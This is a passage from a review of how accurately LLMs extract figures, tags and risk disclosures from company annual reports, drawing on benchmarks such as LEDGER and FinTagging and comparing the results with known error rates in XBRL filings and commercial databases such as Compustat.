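LEDGER, a test built by Moslonka and colleagues in 2026, requires a model to read a whole annual report. The team scored four open models on 494 reports from 111 companies, with 13,519 reference values. The models either looked up one figure per question or filled in all 31 figures in one pass.

The published precision and recall also show how the models failed, because recall divided by precision is the share of values a model attempted. The last two columns below come from this calculation.

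| Model | One at a time: correct | All 31: correct | All 31: wrong value | All 31: left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4% | 77.2% | 13% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 65.7% | 24% | 10% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 15.0% | 65.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 87.9% | 41.4% | 54% | 5% |

Users can see that a blank cell is missing a value, but a wrong value looks like any other number. Ministral's result is therefore much worse than its recall suggests, because it filled in 95% of the cells and got more than half of the table wrong. Nemotron, by contrast, left the most cells blank but made fewer wrong entries than gpt-oss-20b, which had almost the same recall.

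Nemotron's 15.0% in the one-at-a-time test came from a scale error that it repeated across reports. It answered about 98% of the questions, so the errors would not appear as gaps in a dataset. Comparing each value with last year's would catch the error only if last year's value came from another source. If Nemotron had extracted both, the two values would probably be wrong by the same factor and the growth rate would look normal.

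Part of the fall from 91.4% to 77.2% comes from a difference in the test data. The single-question test used 10,000 values that Moslonka and colleagues had located on at least one page of the report. The 31-figure test used all 13,519, including any that the report does not print in the expected form. Comparing the two methods on the same 10,000 values would isolate the effect of asking for many figures at once.

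The team accepted a value only if it was within 0.05% of the reference. This rule would reject the concept error at Brackwater, the invented company from the first section, where total revenue exceeded net sales by 0.7%. It would also reject a rounded figure from the chief executive's letter, such as "$48.3 million" for sales of $48.25 million.

The reference values came mainly from XBRL data for US companies and from Yahoo Finance for others, with another data service, Alpha Vantage, filling some gaps. Moslonka and colleagues warn that these values may contain restated figures or vendor errors, and they publish the source and tag of each one so that others can check. Qwen, the best model, matched 91.4% of the references by reading the reports, so it is unlikely that more than about 9% of the references in that test were wrong.

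The team also tested whether search software could find the right page. It compared a standard keyword method (BM25), a version trained to add related words (SPLADE), and ColBERT, which compares the question with each page word by word. ColBERT did best, but its top five results contained only 37% of the relevant pages, compared with 27% for each of the others. It was the slowest, taking 869 seconds compared with 66 for BM25.

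These percentages slightly understate how well page search works, because a company may print its revenue on many pages and an extraction system needs only one good page. Another measure scores a search 1 if the first relevant page is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. ColBERT averaged 0.475, so there was often a relevant page near the top. However, the team counted a page as relevant even if it mentioned the figure only in passing, and such a page may show the figure rounded or without its unit.

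Before these tests, software had converted the PDFs to text, and 81.5% of tables came out correctly aligned, as the previous section reported. Fifteen people checked this by comparing about 1,150 tables with images of the original pages. Three people graded each of 273 tables, and all three agreed on 87% of them. Qwen still found 91.4% of single figures in these texts, so a misaligned table does not always lead to a wrong answer. The model may work out which column a number belongs to, or find the same figure in another table.

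### Choosing the right tag

The US taxonomy is much longer than LEDGER's list of 31 items, and models in the *FinTagging* test had to choose from 17,688 concepts. The test uses 142 annual reports, filed between February 2023 and February 2025, that contain 261,457 tagged numbers. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform, but the test's design shows where tagging goes wrong.

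Models first had to find the numbers in a passage or table and classify each by type, such as a sum of money, a percentage or a number of shares. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with an F1 score of 69%. It found 84% of the numbers, but only 59% of what it returned was right. GPT-4o's F1 score was 54%. Some models returned very few numbers. Qwen3-32B found only 18% of those present, though about 70% of what it returned was right.

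The next step was to match each number to a concept. All three models asked to choose directly from the whole taxonomy scored zero. The researchers therefore used semantic search to pick the 200 most similar concepts, and the LLM chose from that list. The list included the right concept for over 65% of the numbers in sentences but less than 30% of those in tables. Overall, it did so for about a third of the numbers, so no model could score above about 33%. The best scored 18.9%.

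The team helped the models past each step in turn to see how errors build up. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Help given | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| The correct numbers | 18.9% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| The correct numbers and a list that includes the right concept | 21.4% | 20.2% | 14.0% |

The top row counts only the answers a model returned, so it overstates the performance of Qwen3-32B, which returned few. Mistakes in finding the numbers lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by about eight percentage points, and a poor list of candidates lowered it by about two and a half. Most of the errors remained after the team removed both problems. Even when the right concept was among the candidates, the best model chose a wrong one almost four times out of five.

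The small gain from a perfect list is odd, since the search had missed the right concept for two-thirds of the numbers. If the lists were otherwise similar, DeepSeek-V3 recognised the missing concept in only about 4% of these cases once the team supplied it. Part of the explanation may be that the models had too little information. The number, its type and its surrounding context averaged about 60 tokens. For a table cell, this may leave out the title or the rows above that would tell an accountant which kind of debt or tax the number refers to.

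The scoring was also strict, accepting only the concept that the company itself had chosen, although two accountants might reasonably tag the same figure differently. Two junior analysts independently checked a sample of the reference tags and agreed on 96% of them, so the tags are probably sound. However, the analysts checked only whether the chosen tag was correct, not whether another tag would also be acceptable.

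Models trained on tagged filings did poorly on rare concepts. SECBERT, a small language model for SEC filings, beat the LLMs on common concepts, with an F1 score of 17.8% against DeepSeek-V3's 11.6% when every number counts equally. When every concept counts equally, including rare ones, SECBERT scored 2.0% and DeepSeek-V3 6.6%.

Most users don't need to choose among the thousands of narrowly defined concepts in the full taxonomy. Software can copy the tags from an Inline XBRL filing, and someone extracting data from an untagged PDF usually wants a few dozen items. Choosing between "revenue" and "gross profit" is much easier, and the LEDGER results are a better guide to performance on that task. The full taxonomy matters mainly to companies that want an LLM to tag their own reports, and the scores on it are a reason for them to have an accountant check every tag.

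### Segments, credit lines and other scattered figures

Large companies break down their results by segment, meaning a line of business or a region. Managers decide how to define the segments, and the figures are spread across tables and paragraphs in the notes. Commercial databases miss some of these figures. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* gives the example of the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, whose 2017 segments appear in its 10-K but not in Compustat's Historical Segments, a widely used database. Databases also tend to omit the lower level of a breakdown. For example, Adobe divides its Digital Media segment into Creative Cloud and Document Cloud, but a researcher who uses only the database would usually not see that split.

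The researchers used an LLM to extract segment data from 7,653 10-Ks filed by S&P 500 companies for 2000 to 2025. They describe the model as based on GPT-4.1 in one place and as GPT-4.1-mini in another. They then checked 100 extracted values by hand for each of three random groups of 30 filings. For the main segments, 97%, 91% and 94% of the values were correct, an average error rate of 6%. For the lower-level breakdowns, 86%, 77% and 88% were correct, an average error rate of about 16%.

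The software was good at identifying filings with more than one segment, and its counts matched the human counts in all three groups. It slightly overcounted filings with a lower-level breakdown, reporting 14 and 16 in the first two groups, where the researchers found 13 in each.

These percentages measure only precision. The researchers sampled values that the software had extracted, so segments it had missed could not appear in the sample. This gap is important because the project was meant to recover data that databases leave out. To measure recall, someone would have to read a sample of filings, list every segment figure in them and count how many the software had found. The paper also shows the system matching Intel's figures for individual Asian countries to the broader regions that Texas Instruments reports, but only as an illustration, without measuring the accuracy of the matching.

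*Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* tested how well models extract four items from short passages of 10-Ks. It counted an answer as correct only if the year, the amount and the scope (whole group or part of it) were all right. The best F1 scores were 83% for cash, 77% for research spending, 48% for short-term debt and 42% for credit facilities. Qwen-2.5 14B did best on cash and Llama-3.3 70B on the other three. The paper dates from September 2026, but all its models are from 2024, so current models probably score higher. The order of difficulty is more likely to last, since it follows from how companies write their reports.

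Credit facilities are hard to extract partly because a single paragraph can contain several amounts that fit the description. Suppose Brackwater has a $6 million credit line with an option to increase it to $9 million, and has borrowed $2 million so far. The researchers' rules use the active limit of $6 million and ignore the option. Another user might want the $2 million. Short-term debt presents a different problem. If a company writes that it has "no commercial paper outstanding", the correct entry is zero, because a blank would mean that the report gave no information.

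Telling the smallest model, Llama-3 8B, what to leave out made its results worse. When the prompt for short-term debt included more exclusions, precision rose from 44% to 52%, but recall fell from 37% to 23% because the model left out correct values along with wrong ones. For credit facilities, its F1 score fell from 35% to 19%. The researchers call this "constraint paralysis" and attribute it to conflicting rules that overload a small model, but their test measured only the scores, not the cause. Llama-3.3 70B handled detailed instructions better. Someone who has to use a small model could ask it for every candidate amount and then apply the exclusions in ordinary code.

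The samples are small, with 47 passages for cash and 100 for each of the other items. The gap between Qwen's 83% and Llama-3.3 70B's 72% on cash is therefore only about five passages, which is weak evidence for the paper's claim that Qwen is a specialist in tables. The models were also given the relevant passage, whereas a complete system would have to find it first and would miss some values at that step.

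## Controlled tests on narrative disclosures

Deciding what to extract from narrative text rarely has a single right answer, as it usually does for a sales figure. For example, Brackwater's report might contain the sentence "New tariffs on steel could raise our costs." A researcher counting risks would record it. A researcher counting economic shocks that have already hit companies would not, because "could" describes something that may never happen. A credit analyst looking for warnings might want it only if steel is a large part of Brackwater's costs. The user has to define what counts before anyone can judge whether an extraction is correct.

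People who share a definition can still disagree about how to apply it. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two researchers used the same written guide to label sentences about AI risks in 10-Ks. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 for societal risks but only 0.60 for competitive risks. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

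Expert raters can show almost no agreement when the questions are open-ended. Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, asked five LLMs ten questions about the business sections of 21 10-Ks from large technology companies, and five experts scored each answer from 1 to 5. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, ranged from −0.07 to 0.13, and even for factual accuracy it was never above about 0.10. Most answers scored close to 4, which left little variation for the raters to agree on, so these numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement.

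Human disagreement limits what an accuracy score can show. The two researchers who labelled AI risks agreed on competitive risks 82% of the time. A model that matched one of them 82% of the time might do as well as a second person.

### One set of reports, three definitions of AI risk

The choice of definition can change a headline result about tenfold. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to label passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk. The share fell to 30% if the text had to link the risk to AI explicitly, and to 4.3% if the report had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete detail, such as controls or measurable targets.

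The growth rate depends much less on how AI risk disclosure is defined than the share of reports does. Between 2020 and 2025, the share with any mention of AI risk rose from 2.8% to 41.2%, and the share with a detailed mention rose from 0.3% to 4.3%. Both increased about fourteenfold, although the 0.3% is only about three reports.

Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages labelled by one person. The "risk" label had a precision of 82% and a recall of 97%. The "adoption" label, for companies that say they already use AI, had the same recall but a precision of only 57%. This means the model applied it to about 250 passages when only 147 qualified.

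The model and the person agreed least on the type of risk. The model could assign one or more of ten categories, and its choices overlapped with the person's by 0.33 on average, where 1 means identical sets. A passage scores 0.33 if, for example, the person chose cybersecurity and the model chose cybersecurity, regulation and reputation. Jaworski and Sutton inspected the model's extra labels and found many of them reasonable.

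The annotator later reviewed every disagreement with the model and picked the better answer. This probably favours the model, because nobody rechecked passages where both had made the same mistake. The test passages came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on reports from small companies or earlier years.

### Rejected responses and selection bias

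Gun's *From Prompt to Variable* isolates the effect of such choices by keeping the models' answers fixed. Gun ran four LLMs on sections of the 15,600 10-Ks: Google's Gemma 4 in two sizes (26B and 31B), Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. After storing the responses, Gun applied different rules to them without rerunning the models. Gun calls each model, together with its settings, a configuration.

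Gun's original pipeline excluded a model's entire response from the dataset if any of its three lists (risk factors, past shocks and expected shocks) failed a check, which is how it lost the valid Skyworks record.

Under this rule, each configuration lost 2% to 12% of the 12,398 available risk-factor sections. Because the configurations failed on different filings, only 77.6% of the sections were usable in all four. When Gun judged each list separately, the usable share rose to 98.6% for past shocks but only to 77.8% for the risk factors themselves, because the risk-factor list had usually caused the rejection.

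Leaving aside sections with almost no text, the joint rule kept 48% of sections filed in 2000 and 85% of those filed in 2025. It kept about 92% of sections under 10,000 characters but only about three-quarters of longer ones, probably because a long section yields more quotations that can fail a check. The remaining sample therefore overrepresents short, recent sections, and because of this selection bias, results from it may not hold for companies in general.

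Suppose a system reads 1,000 reports and the rule accepts 800 responses, of which 480 record a shock. If a researcher counts the 200 rejected responses as "no shock", the rate is 480/1,000, or 48%. This can be too low but not too high, because some rejected responses may have contained a shock. Leaving them out gives 480/800, or 60%, which could be too low or too high, depending on what they contained.

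Gun uses a method from the economist Charles Manski to find the possible range for the share of reports that contain a shock, without guessing how many of the 200 rejected responses do. The share is 48% if none of them do and 68% (680/1,000) if all of them do. In general, let *d* be the share of all reports with an accepted shock record, *r* the share of responses accepted, and *p* the unknown share of rejected responses that contain a shock. The full share is then *d* + (1 − *r*)*p*. Since *p* is between 0 and 1, the full share lies between *d* and *d* + (1 − *r*).

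Now suppose judging each list separately recovers 180 of the 200 rejected responses, and 150 of these contain a shock. The researcher then has 630 reports with a shock and 20 unknown, so the range narrows to 63% to 65%. The earlier estimate of 60% was too low because shocks were more common in the rejected responses.

In Gun's data, separate acceptance narrowed the range from 65.3–90.3% to 86.3–87.9% for sections with real text in which at least one configuration recorded a past shock. The range covers only what the models would have recorded, not whether the records were correct.

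The average rose only slightly, from 87.1% to 87.7%, and most of the regression results based on it changed by a point or less. The largest gap was around the financial crisis, with the share for reports filed in 2009 rising from 79.5% to 83.5%. The stricter rule therefore had little effect on most of Gun's results, but a researcher who had kept only the accepted responses could not have known that.

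Fixing the check can also help. Most quotations that failed it differed from the filing only in formatting or small omissions. A check that ignored list markers, page numbers and similar clutter recovered about two-thirds of the gain for past shocks, even under the joint rule. Gun designed that check using the same data, so it might do worse on new filings.

All-or-nothing scoring also understates the accuracy of individual items. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) counted an LLM's whole response as wrong if it contained any mistake, which gave 73% accuracy on segments of analysts' research reports.

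### Which sections and labels count

The section rule determines which parts of the report the system uses, and the label rule determines which kinds of shock count. Gun compared four configurations of these rules on 8,987 filings that all four had fully processed. The narrowest configuration uses only the risk factors and counts only named events, such as COVID-19. The broadest also uses the business section and MD&A, and it also counts the residual label for other economic events.

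The table shows the results for the smaller Gemma model, which had the widest swing. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often reports with and without a recorded shock showed signs of covenant distress, after adjusting for year, industry and the length of the risk-factor section. A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as a limit on debt, and signs of distress include a breach or a waiver from the lender. Gun took these signs from a companion study in which the same four models read the same filings.

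| Sections used | Labels counted | Reports with a past shock | Difference in covenant distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Named events | 33.7% | −2.96 |
| Risk factors, business section, MD&A | Named events | 45.6% | −2.06 |
| Risk factors | Named events and residual | 69.0% | +0.02 |
| Risk factors, business section, MD&A | Named events and residual | 89.4% | +5.28 |

A researcher who used the first row would conclude that companies exposed to shocks were less likely to be in trouble with their lenders, while the last row supports the opposite conclusion. Both differences are more than 2.5 times their standard errors, so either would normally count as statistically significant. The sign changed in all four configurations, but the change was large enough to distinguish from chance only for the two Gemma models. For Qwen, the difference barely moved, from −0.2 to +0.3.

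The residual label explains much of the reversal. Under the broadest rules, covenant distress appeared in 10.3% of reports without a shock, 13.7% of those with a named event and 17.6% of those with only the residual label. Some records under that label describe a company's own problems. Two LLM judges each checked 68 of the smaller Gemma model's residual records, and each found 17 that did not concern the whole economy or a whole sector. A company that writes about its own losses is more likely to have broken a loan condition, so the broad measure of shocks partly measures distress.

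Gun tested this by dropping residual records that mentioned words such as "losses" or "default", and the +5.3 fell to +2.1. It fell to +0.1 after Gun also removed reports with no real risk-factor section and adjusted for the length of the other sections. But the word filter was crude and also removed some genuine market events.

The first row also has a problem because in 13.3% of the filings the risk-factor section was only a placeholder, often a notice that a small company was exempt. A system that uses only this section will record no shock for those companies, even if they describe one in MD&A. Without these filings, the share with a recorded shock ranged from 39% to 95%, which was just as wide a range.

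Two rules can also give similar totals while selecting different companies. For the larger Gemma model, adding the business section and MD&A raised the share of reports with a past shock by about 15 points when only named labels counted and 16 points when the residual label was included, but only a third of the reports added under either rule were added under both. A researcher comparing "exposed" companies with the rest would be studying a largely different group depending on the rule, and could not tell this from the totals.

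### How many of the records were valid

Gun had two LLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, judge 700 records without being told which rules had produced them. A record met the strict definition if the quotation supported the event, the event affected the whole economy or a sector, the label was right, and the event had already affected the company. Between 25% and 44% of records passed, depending on the judge and the group of records. Without the last condition, 60% to 65% passed.

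The strict definition was tougher than the four models' instructions, which did not clearly rule out effects that "may" occur, but this explains only a small part of the result. Gun estimated from a second reading by Claude Opus 5.5 that about 45% of the records were correct under the original instructions, compared with 36% under the strict definition. If this is right, many of the shocks in the table above are errors, and the 89.4% in particular should not be read as the share of companies that suffered a shock.

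The two LLM judges may also be wrong. They agreed on 86% of records and rejected all 90 records in which Gun had planted an obvious error, but Gun did not check their verdicts against human coders. Two LLMs can make the same mistake, and in Gun's separate work on repaired quotations, the same two models sometimes agreed on a verdict that both human readers rejected.

Gun also tested for omissions. Of the named events that one configuration found and the first judge accepted, Nemotron also recorded 48% and the larger Gemma model 87%. A blank from a single model is therefore weak evidence that a company reported no shock, but a blank from all four is much stronger. Claude Opus 5.5 reread 40 sections in which no configuration had recorded a past shock and also found none.

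Gun ran each of the four models once. All four are open models that researchers can run or rent cheaply. A frontier model might produce fewer invalid records, but researchers would still have to choose which sections and labels to use, because those choices define what they are measuring.

### Matching risk factors to a fixed list

As with shocks, a fixed list groups different wordings of the same risk factor, such as "currency fluctuation" and "foreign exchange exposure", in one category. In *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs*, Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026) tested a method on the 2024 10-Ks of S&P 500 companies. They work for the data vendor Massive.com, which sells access to the results.

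In their system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first lists the risks in the report and supports each with a quotation, without seeing the fixed list of 140 categories. Semantic search then assigns each quotation to the category with the closest description. Another LLM scores each match from 1 to 5, and the system keeps only those that score 4 or 5.

The judge rated 32.1% of the 16,615 matches poor or very poor. The last step is essential because a search for the closest category always returns one, even when none on the list is suitable. That step left 10,688 matches (64%).

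The filter can also discard genuine risks. The description of the drug and medical-device approval category originally mentioned only "FDA approvals", meaning approvals by the US regulator. About 30% of the category's 179 weak matches concerned approval in places such as the European Union or the UK. The judge marked these down because of the description's wording, so a user counting approval risks would have missed them.

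Another phrase in the same description, "market access restrictions", led to incorrect matches with risks about insurers' payments and rules for drugs already on sale. An AI agent studied these errors and rewrote the description. The new version roughly doubled the gap in similarity scores between correct and incorrect examples, from 0.064 to 0.132. However, the agent had built the examples from the errors it was trying to fix, and the test didn't measure the number of correct matches.

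Dolphin and colleagues also checked whether companies in the same industry had similar risks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.254 within industries and 0.156 across them. The labels therefore contain information, but this test does not measure how many risks the system missed. It appears to have missed some, since only half of the 12 banks received the credit-risk label, although nearly every bank makes loans and warns that borrowers may not repay them.

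### What summaries leave out

Unlike a dataset, a summary has no blank cells to show what is missing. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves nothing in the output to inspect, so every sentence in a summary can be true while an important condition is missing. In *ARC* (2025), a test on legal opinions and other long documents, missing facts were a larger source of error than false ones for every model.

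Summaries of company reports tend to omit the context needed to interpret a result. A summary of Brackwater's report might include the 5% rise in sales but omit that the whole increase came from buying a competitor. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on the MD&A sections of 300 quarterly reports from large US companies. GPT-5.4 mini condensed each section to about 4% of its length. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% in the summaries.

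The researchers then had two other LLMs classify each company's outlook as negative, neutral or positive. The classification differed between the original and the summary in 31.5% of cases. Some of these differences are noise, since the models gave a different classification 7.0% of the time when run on the original again.

Missing context caused some of the changed answers. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back into summaries that had changed the answer, the original answer returned in 37% of cases, compared with only 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. Prompting the summarizer to keep caveats and comparisons cut the rate of changed answers from 31.5% to 21.2% without increasing the number of bullet points. The study used LLMs in place of human analysts, and a changed answer is not always a worse one. Still, the results show that two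 users of the same report could reach different views because one had only the summary.

Summaries can also omit a disclosure. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, wrote a specific risk for each of 12 companies, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition the company was close to breaching, and inserted it into the company's 10-K. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, then took notes on the report one section at a time. None of the 12 sets of notes contained the inserted risk.

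The notes also missed the risk in all 24 tests on documents of about 2,000 tokens, which the model could read in one go, so document length was not the main cause. The model started each set of notes with basic facts such as revenue, expenses and cash, and often ran out of space mid-sentence. When Liu and Liu asked directly about the matter, the same model found the risk for all 12 companies, even in documents of 128,000 tokens.

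This is an extreme case, because the model had not had the further training that chat models receive and the notes had a tight length limit. A stronger model with more space would probably keep more. The same problem could still affect other systems, because a general instruction to summarize leaves the model to choose what matters, and a single paragraph about a loan condition competes for space with everything else in the report.

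*How to Analyze 10-K Filings With LLMs (Without Getting Fooled)*, a post on FutureSearch's company blog, gives an informal account of similar losses when ordinary chatbots summarized the 10-Ks of S&P 500 companies for long-term forecasts. The summaries favoured business descriptions, strategy and environmental or social statements, and did not reliably include details such as profit margins by segment, growing dependence on one customer, or legal claims with dollar amounts. One detail needed for the forecasts was a freeze on Alliant Energy's electricity rates in Iowa from October 2025 to September 2029, during an $11 billion investment programme. A summary that mentions only a "rate agreement" does not help forecast profits for those years.

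The author recommends a separate prompt for each type of detail, which fits Liu and Liu's finding that direct questions work better than general notes. The evidence is only one person's experience, and the list of important details reflects one purpose. The author tells the model to ignore descriptions of accounting policies unless they have changed, but a regulator checking whether a company applies its policies correctly would need those descriptions.

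## Audits of filed data and commercial databases

The tests of LLMs on reported figures took most of their reference values from companies' XBRL data or commercial databases, both of which contain mistakes. Regulators and accounting researchers documented many of these mistakes before LLMs came into use, and their findings provide a baseline for the accuracy of financial data produced by people and conventional software.

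The SEC warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of its *Financial Statement Data Sets*, because the data comes from the companies and the SEC may add errors when it extracts and compiles it. The SEC publishes each figure as filed, so the dataset repeats any wrong tag or sign in a company's filing. In December 2024 the SEC reprocessed the files to include only figures shown on the main statements, so two studies of the same year may use different rows if they rely on different versions.

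### Wrong tags, signs and scales in filed reports

National regulators in the EU and neighbouring countries check the tags in some annual reports each year. They examined the tagging of 613 listed companies in 2025 and took action in 80 cases (13%), according to ESMA's *2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* (2026). In 74 of those cases, the company only had to correct the problem in a future report, so the original mistakes probably remain in the published files.

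The 13% is not an error rate for European filings, because regulators choose companies partly by risk and don't act on every mistake they find. Their practices also differ. Austria acted on 15 of the 24 reports it examined, while Bulgaria acted on none of its 124.

A closer review of the balance sheets of 88 companies, which the regulators also chose by risk, shows more clearly what goes wrong.

| Problem | Companies |
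|---|---|
| Tag did not match the item | 12 |
| Tags in the balance sheet and the notes did not match | 10 |
| Required tag missing from a note | 6 |
| Company created its own tag although a standard one existed | 6 |
| Amount in the balance sheet had no tag | 5 |
| Company's own tag linked to an unsuitable standard tag | 3 |
| Sign, scale or accuracy error | 2 |

A company can appear in several rows, and some checks did not apply to all 88 companies. Wrong tags were more common than wrong numbers, at least in the balance sheet, which contains few negative figures. ESMA notes that sign and scale errors are more frequent in the other main statements. ESMA has since made errors in tagged cash flow statements a priority for 2025 reports, according to XBRL International's *ESMA warns preparers by flagging common tagging pitfalls* (2025).

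A typical tagging mistake involves goodwill, the amount a company pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. Some companies reported goodwill and other intangible assets as one figure but tagged it as intangible assets *other than* goodwill. The number is right, but a program that reads the tag will overstate the company's patents, software and similar assets by the amount of the goodwill.

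The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) also found scale errors. Its *Structured Digital Reporting* (2026) is based on a detailed review of 30 listed companies' reports and software analysis of the wider market. It lists earnings per share as one of the most common sources of error, but does not count how many companies made each mistake. A company might correctly print 45 pence per share while its data file contains £45, usually because the preparer applied one scale to every figure in a table. XBRL has no advantage on scale errors when the company itself enters the wrong scale.

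The FRC (2025) reported that companies had resolved the basic errors of previous years, but the 2026 review still found problems that simple checks would have caught. Some companies seem to have filed without fixing problems their own validation software had flagged.

### The Data Quality Committee's rules

In the US, most of the published evidence comes from the Data Quality Committee of XBRL US, which has written free validation rules since 2015. Pryde (2024), the head of XBRL US, explains that a rule can detect a wrong concept, a negative value that should be positive, or a date that doesn't fit the report. XBRL US reported 135 automated checks as of January 2024.

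The first rules that XBRL US wrote for checking filings seem to have reduced errors. XBRL US (2016) found that filings in the first quarter of 2016 had 64% fewer errors of the kinds the rules covered than filings a year earlier. These errors fell by 70% for the largest companies and 60% for smaller ones. XBRL US was evaluating its own rules, but anyone can check the result by running them on public filings.

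Errors can cluster in a few companies. In the first quarter of 2020, the committee found about 4,000 facts with a misused axis, the XBRL label that shows which part of a company a figure covers. Roughly a quarter of them came from 21 companies, according to the committee's chair in a press release carried by TMCnet (2020). The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which maintains the US taxonomy, had moved the label for a parent company to a different axis, and these companies had not noticed. A program that relies on that label to tell the parent company from the group could make a wrong-scope error.

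The FASB began adding the committee's rules to an official taxonomy in 2020, and the SEC's filing system now notifies companies when they break one. XBRL US's *Filing Results* lists violations by company for both SEC and European filings, so test designers can remove flagged values from their reference data. The *FinAuditing* test instead uses such errors as questions for LLMs.

A filing that passes every rule can still contain errors. A rule can reject a negative value for an item that is always positive, but it will usually miss a plausible positive number with a neighbouring tag, such as the total revenue that Brackwater's software recorded as net sales. Error counts based on the rules are therefore minimums, and they leave out many of the concept errors that regulators found by reading reports.

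### Custom tags

SEC rules allow extensions, or custom tags, only when no standard tag is appropriate. If a company creates one unnecessarily, a program that searches for the standard tag will miss the reported figure. The FRC cites a company that created a tag for "property, plant and equipment other than capital work in progress". The company had already tagged its work in progress separately, so the standard tag for property, plant and equipment would have been enough.

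European and UK rules require companies to link, or "anchor", each extension to a related standard tag, so that a program that doesn't recognise the extension can use the anchor to classify it. This works only if the anchor is accurate and specific. The FRC found extensions for long-term assets anchored to tags for short-term assets, and others with anchors too broad to give much information about the item.

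Unnecessary custom tags may also signal wider problems in a company's reporting. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) reports that US companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags. Companies that used them heavily were also more likely to receive SEC comment letters, in which the agency's staff ask a company to explain or improve its disclosures. These are correlations, and a complicated business might lead to both custom tags and weak controls.

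One study found that companies used a smaller proportion of custom tags after SEC scrutiny, and that the custom tags the SEC had reviewed made reports more informative for investors. Software that discards every custom tag would therefore lose useful data.

### Commercial databases before LLMs

Many analysts and researchers use a vendor's database instead of XBRL. The best-studied is S&P Global's Compustat. *Lost in Standardization* (Du, Huddart and Jiang, 2021) reproduces a January 2020 message in which S&P's support staff wrote that company accounts were "still collected using full manual collection". Staff read each filing and placed its figures under Compustat's definitions, using judgement when an item didn't clearly fit. Studies of Compustat from before 2020 therefore measure the work of trained staff, although S&P may have changed its methods since.

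Liu (2020), in *Data Quality Problems Troubling Business and Financial Researchers*, reviewed 98 articles published since 1974 on problems with commercial databases. He sorted the problems into 11 categories, including missing values, errors, standardisation and later changes to historical data.

Error rates can be very low when everyone agrees on how a figure is defined. Liu describes a 1980 study that compared monthly share returns in Compustat and CRSP, a database of share prices from the University of Chicago, and found error rates of about one in 1,000 for Compustat and one in 10,000 for CRSP. Share returns are easier to record than accounting figures, so these rates are probably the best to expect from a database of company accounts.

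Differences are much larger for accounting figures. In *Data differences*, Tallapally, Luehlfing and Motha compared revenue in Compustat and XBRL for 27 large US companies, with financial years ending between mid-2009 and mid-2010. The figures were identical for 20 companies and differed by less than 1% for five, but Compustat's figure was 4.8% lower for Chevron and 8.6% lower for ExxonMobil ($275,564 million against $301,500 million).

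Net income matched for all 27 companies, which suggests that Compustat had moved amounts between income statement lines rather than misread them. The researchers could explain only ExxonMobil's gap from other lines in the statement. It probably consists of sales taxes that the company counted as revenue and Compustat did not.

A single rule for adjusting reported figures can make a database differ greatly and consistently from company reports. *A wrench in the COGS* (Bostwick, Lambert and Donelan, 2016) compared cost of goods sold in Compustat and in company reports for 2008 to 2011. On average, cost of goods sold was 7.5% lower in Compustat, and gross margin (sales minus cost of goods sold) was 14.3% higher. Most of the difference came from Compustat's adjustment for depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and equipment.

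### Standardisation or error

Vendors adjust reported figures because companies present the same costs differently. One manufacturer may include factory depreciation in cost of sales while another shows it on a separate line. Their reported gross margins would make the second look more profitable even if their costs were the same.

The next table applies this to Hollin Pumps, the invented company whose revenue was $12,345,000. In this example, Hollin's cost of sales includes $555,000 of depreciation, and the company also spent $240,000 closing a warehouse. Under its rules, the vendor shows depreciation separately and excludes one-off charges, such as the closure, from operating income.

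| Thousands of dollars | Hollin's 10-K | Vendor's database |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12,345 | 12,345 |
| Cost of sales | 7,405 | 6,850 |
| Gross profit | 4,940 | 5,495 |
| Selling and office costs | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Depreciation | In cost of sales | 555 |
| Warehouse closure | 240 | Below operating income |
| Operating income | 1,600 | 1,840 |

The vendor's operating income of 1,840 is 15% higher than the 1,600 Hollin reported, but neither figure is a mistake. The vendor's figure may be better for forecasting next year's profit. The whole difference of 240 comes from the warehouse, because moving depreciation changed gross profit but not operating income. It would have been an error if the vendor's staff had typed 1,480 instead of 1,840.

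Outsiders often cannot tell whether a discrepancy in a database is an error or a classification choice. Du and colleagues examine the 2019 cash flow statement of DSP Group, a US chip company. Compustat left the field for the change in receivables blank because it had put the amount, −$1.9 million, in a catch-all field for other assets and liabilities. The blank could mislead someone who needed that item, but moving the amount did not affect the total.

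The total change in operating capital still differed, at $3.7 million in Compustat and $0.9 million in the filing. The $2.8 million gap equals the change in deferred taxes, which Compustat did not include in any of the five fields that researchers usually add up. Du and colleagues call this an omission, but Compustat may have deliberately recorded deferred taxes in a field outside the usual formula. In that case, Compustat's data would be sound and researchers would be using it incorrectly.

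### Effects on published findings

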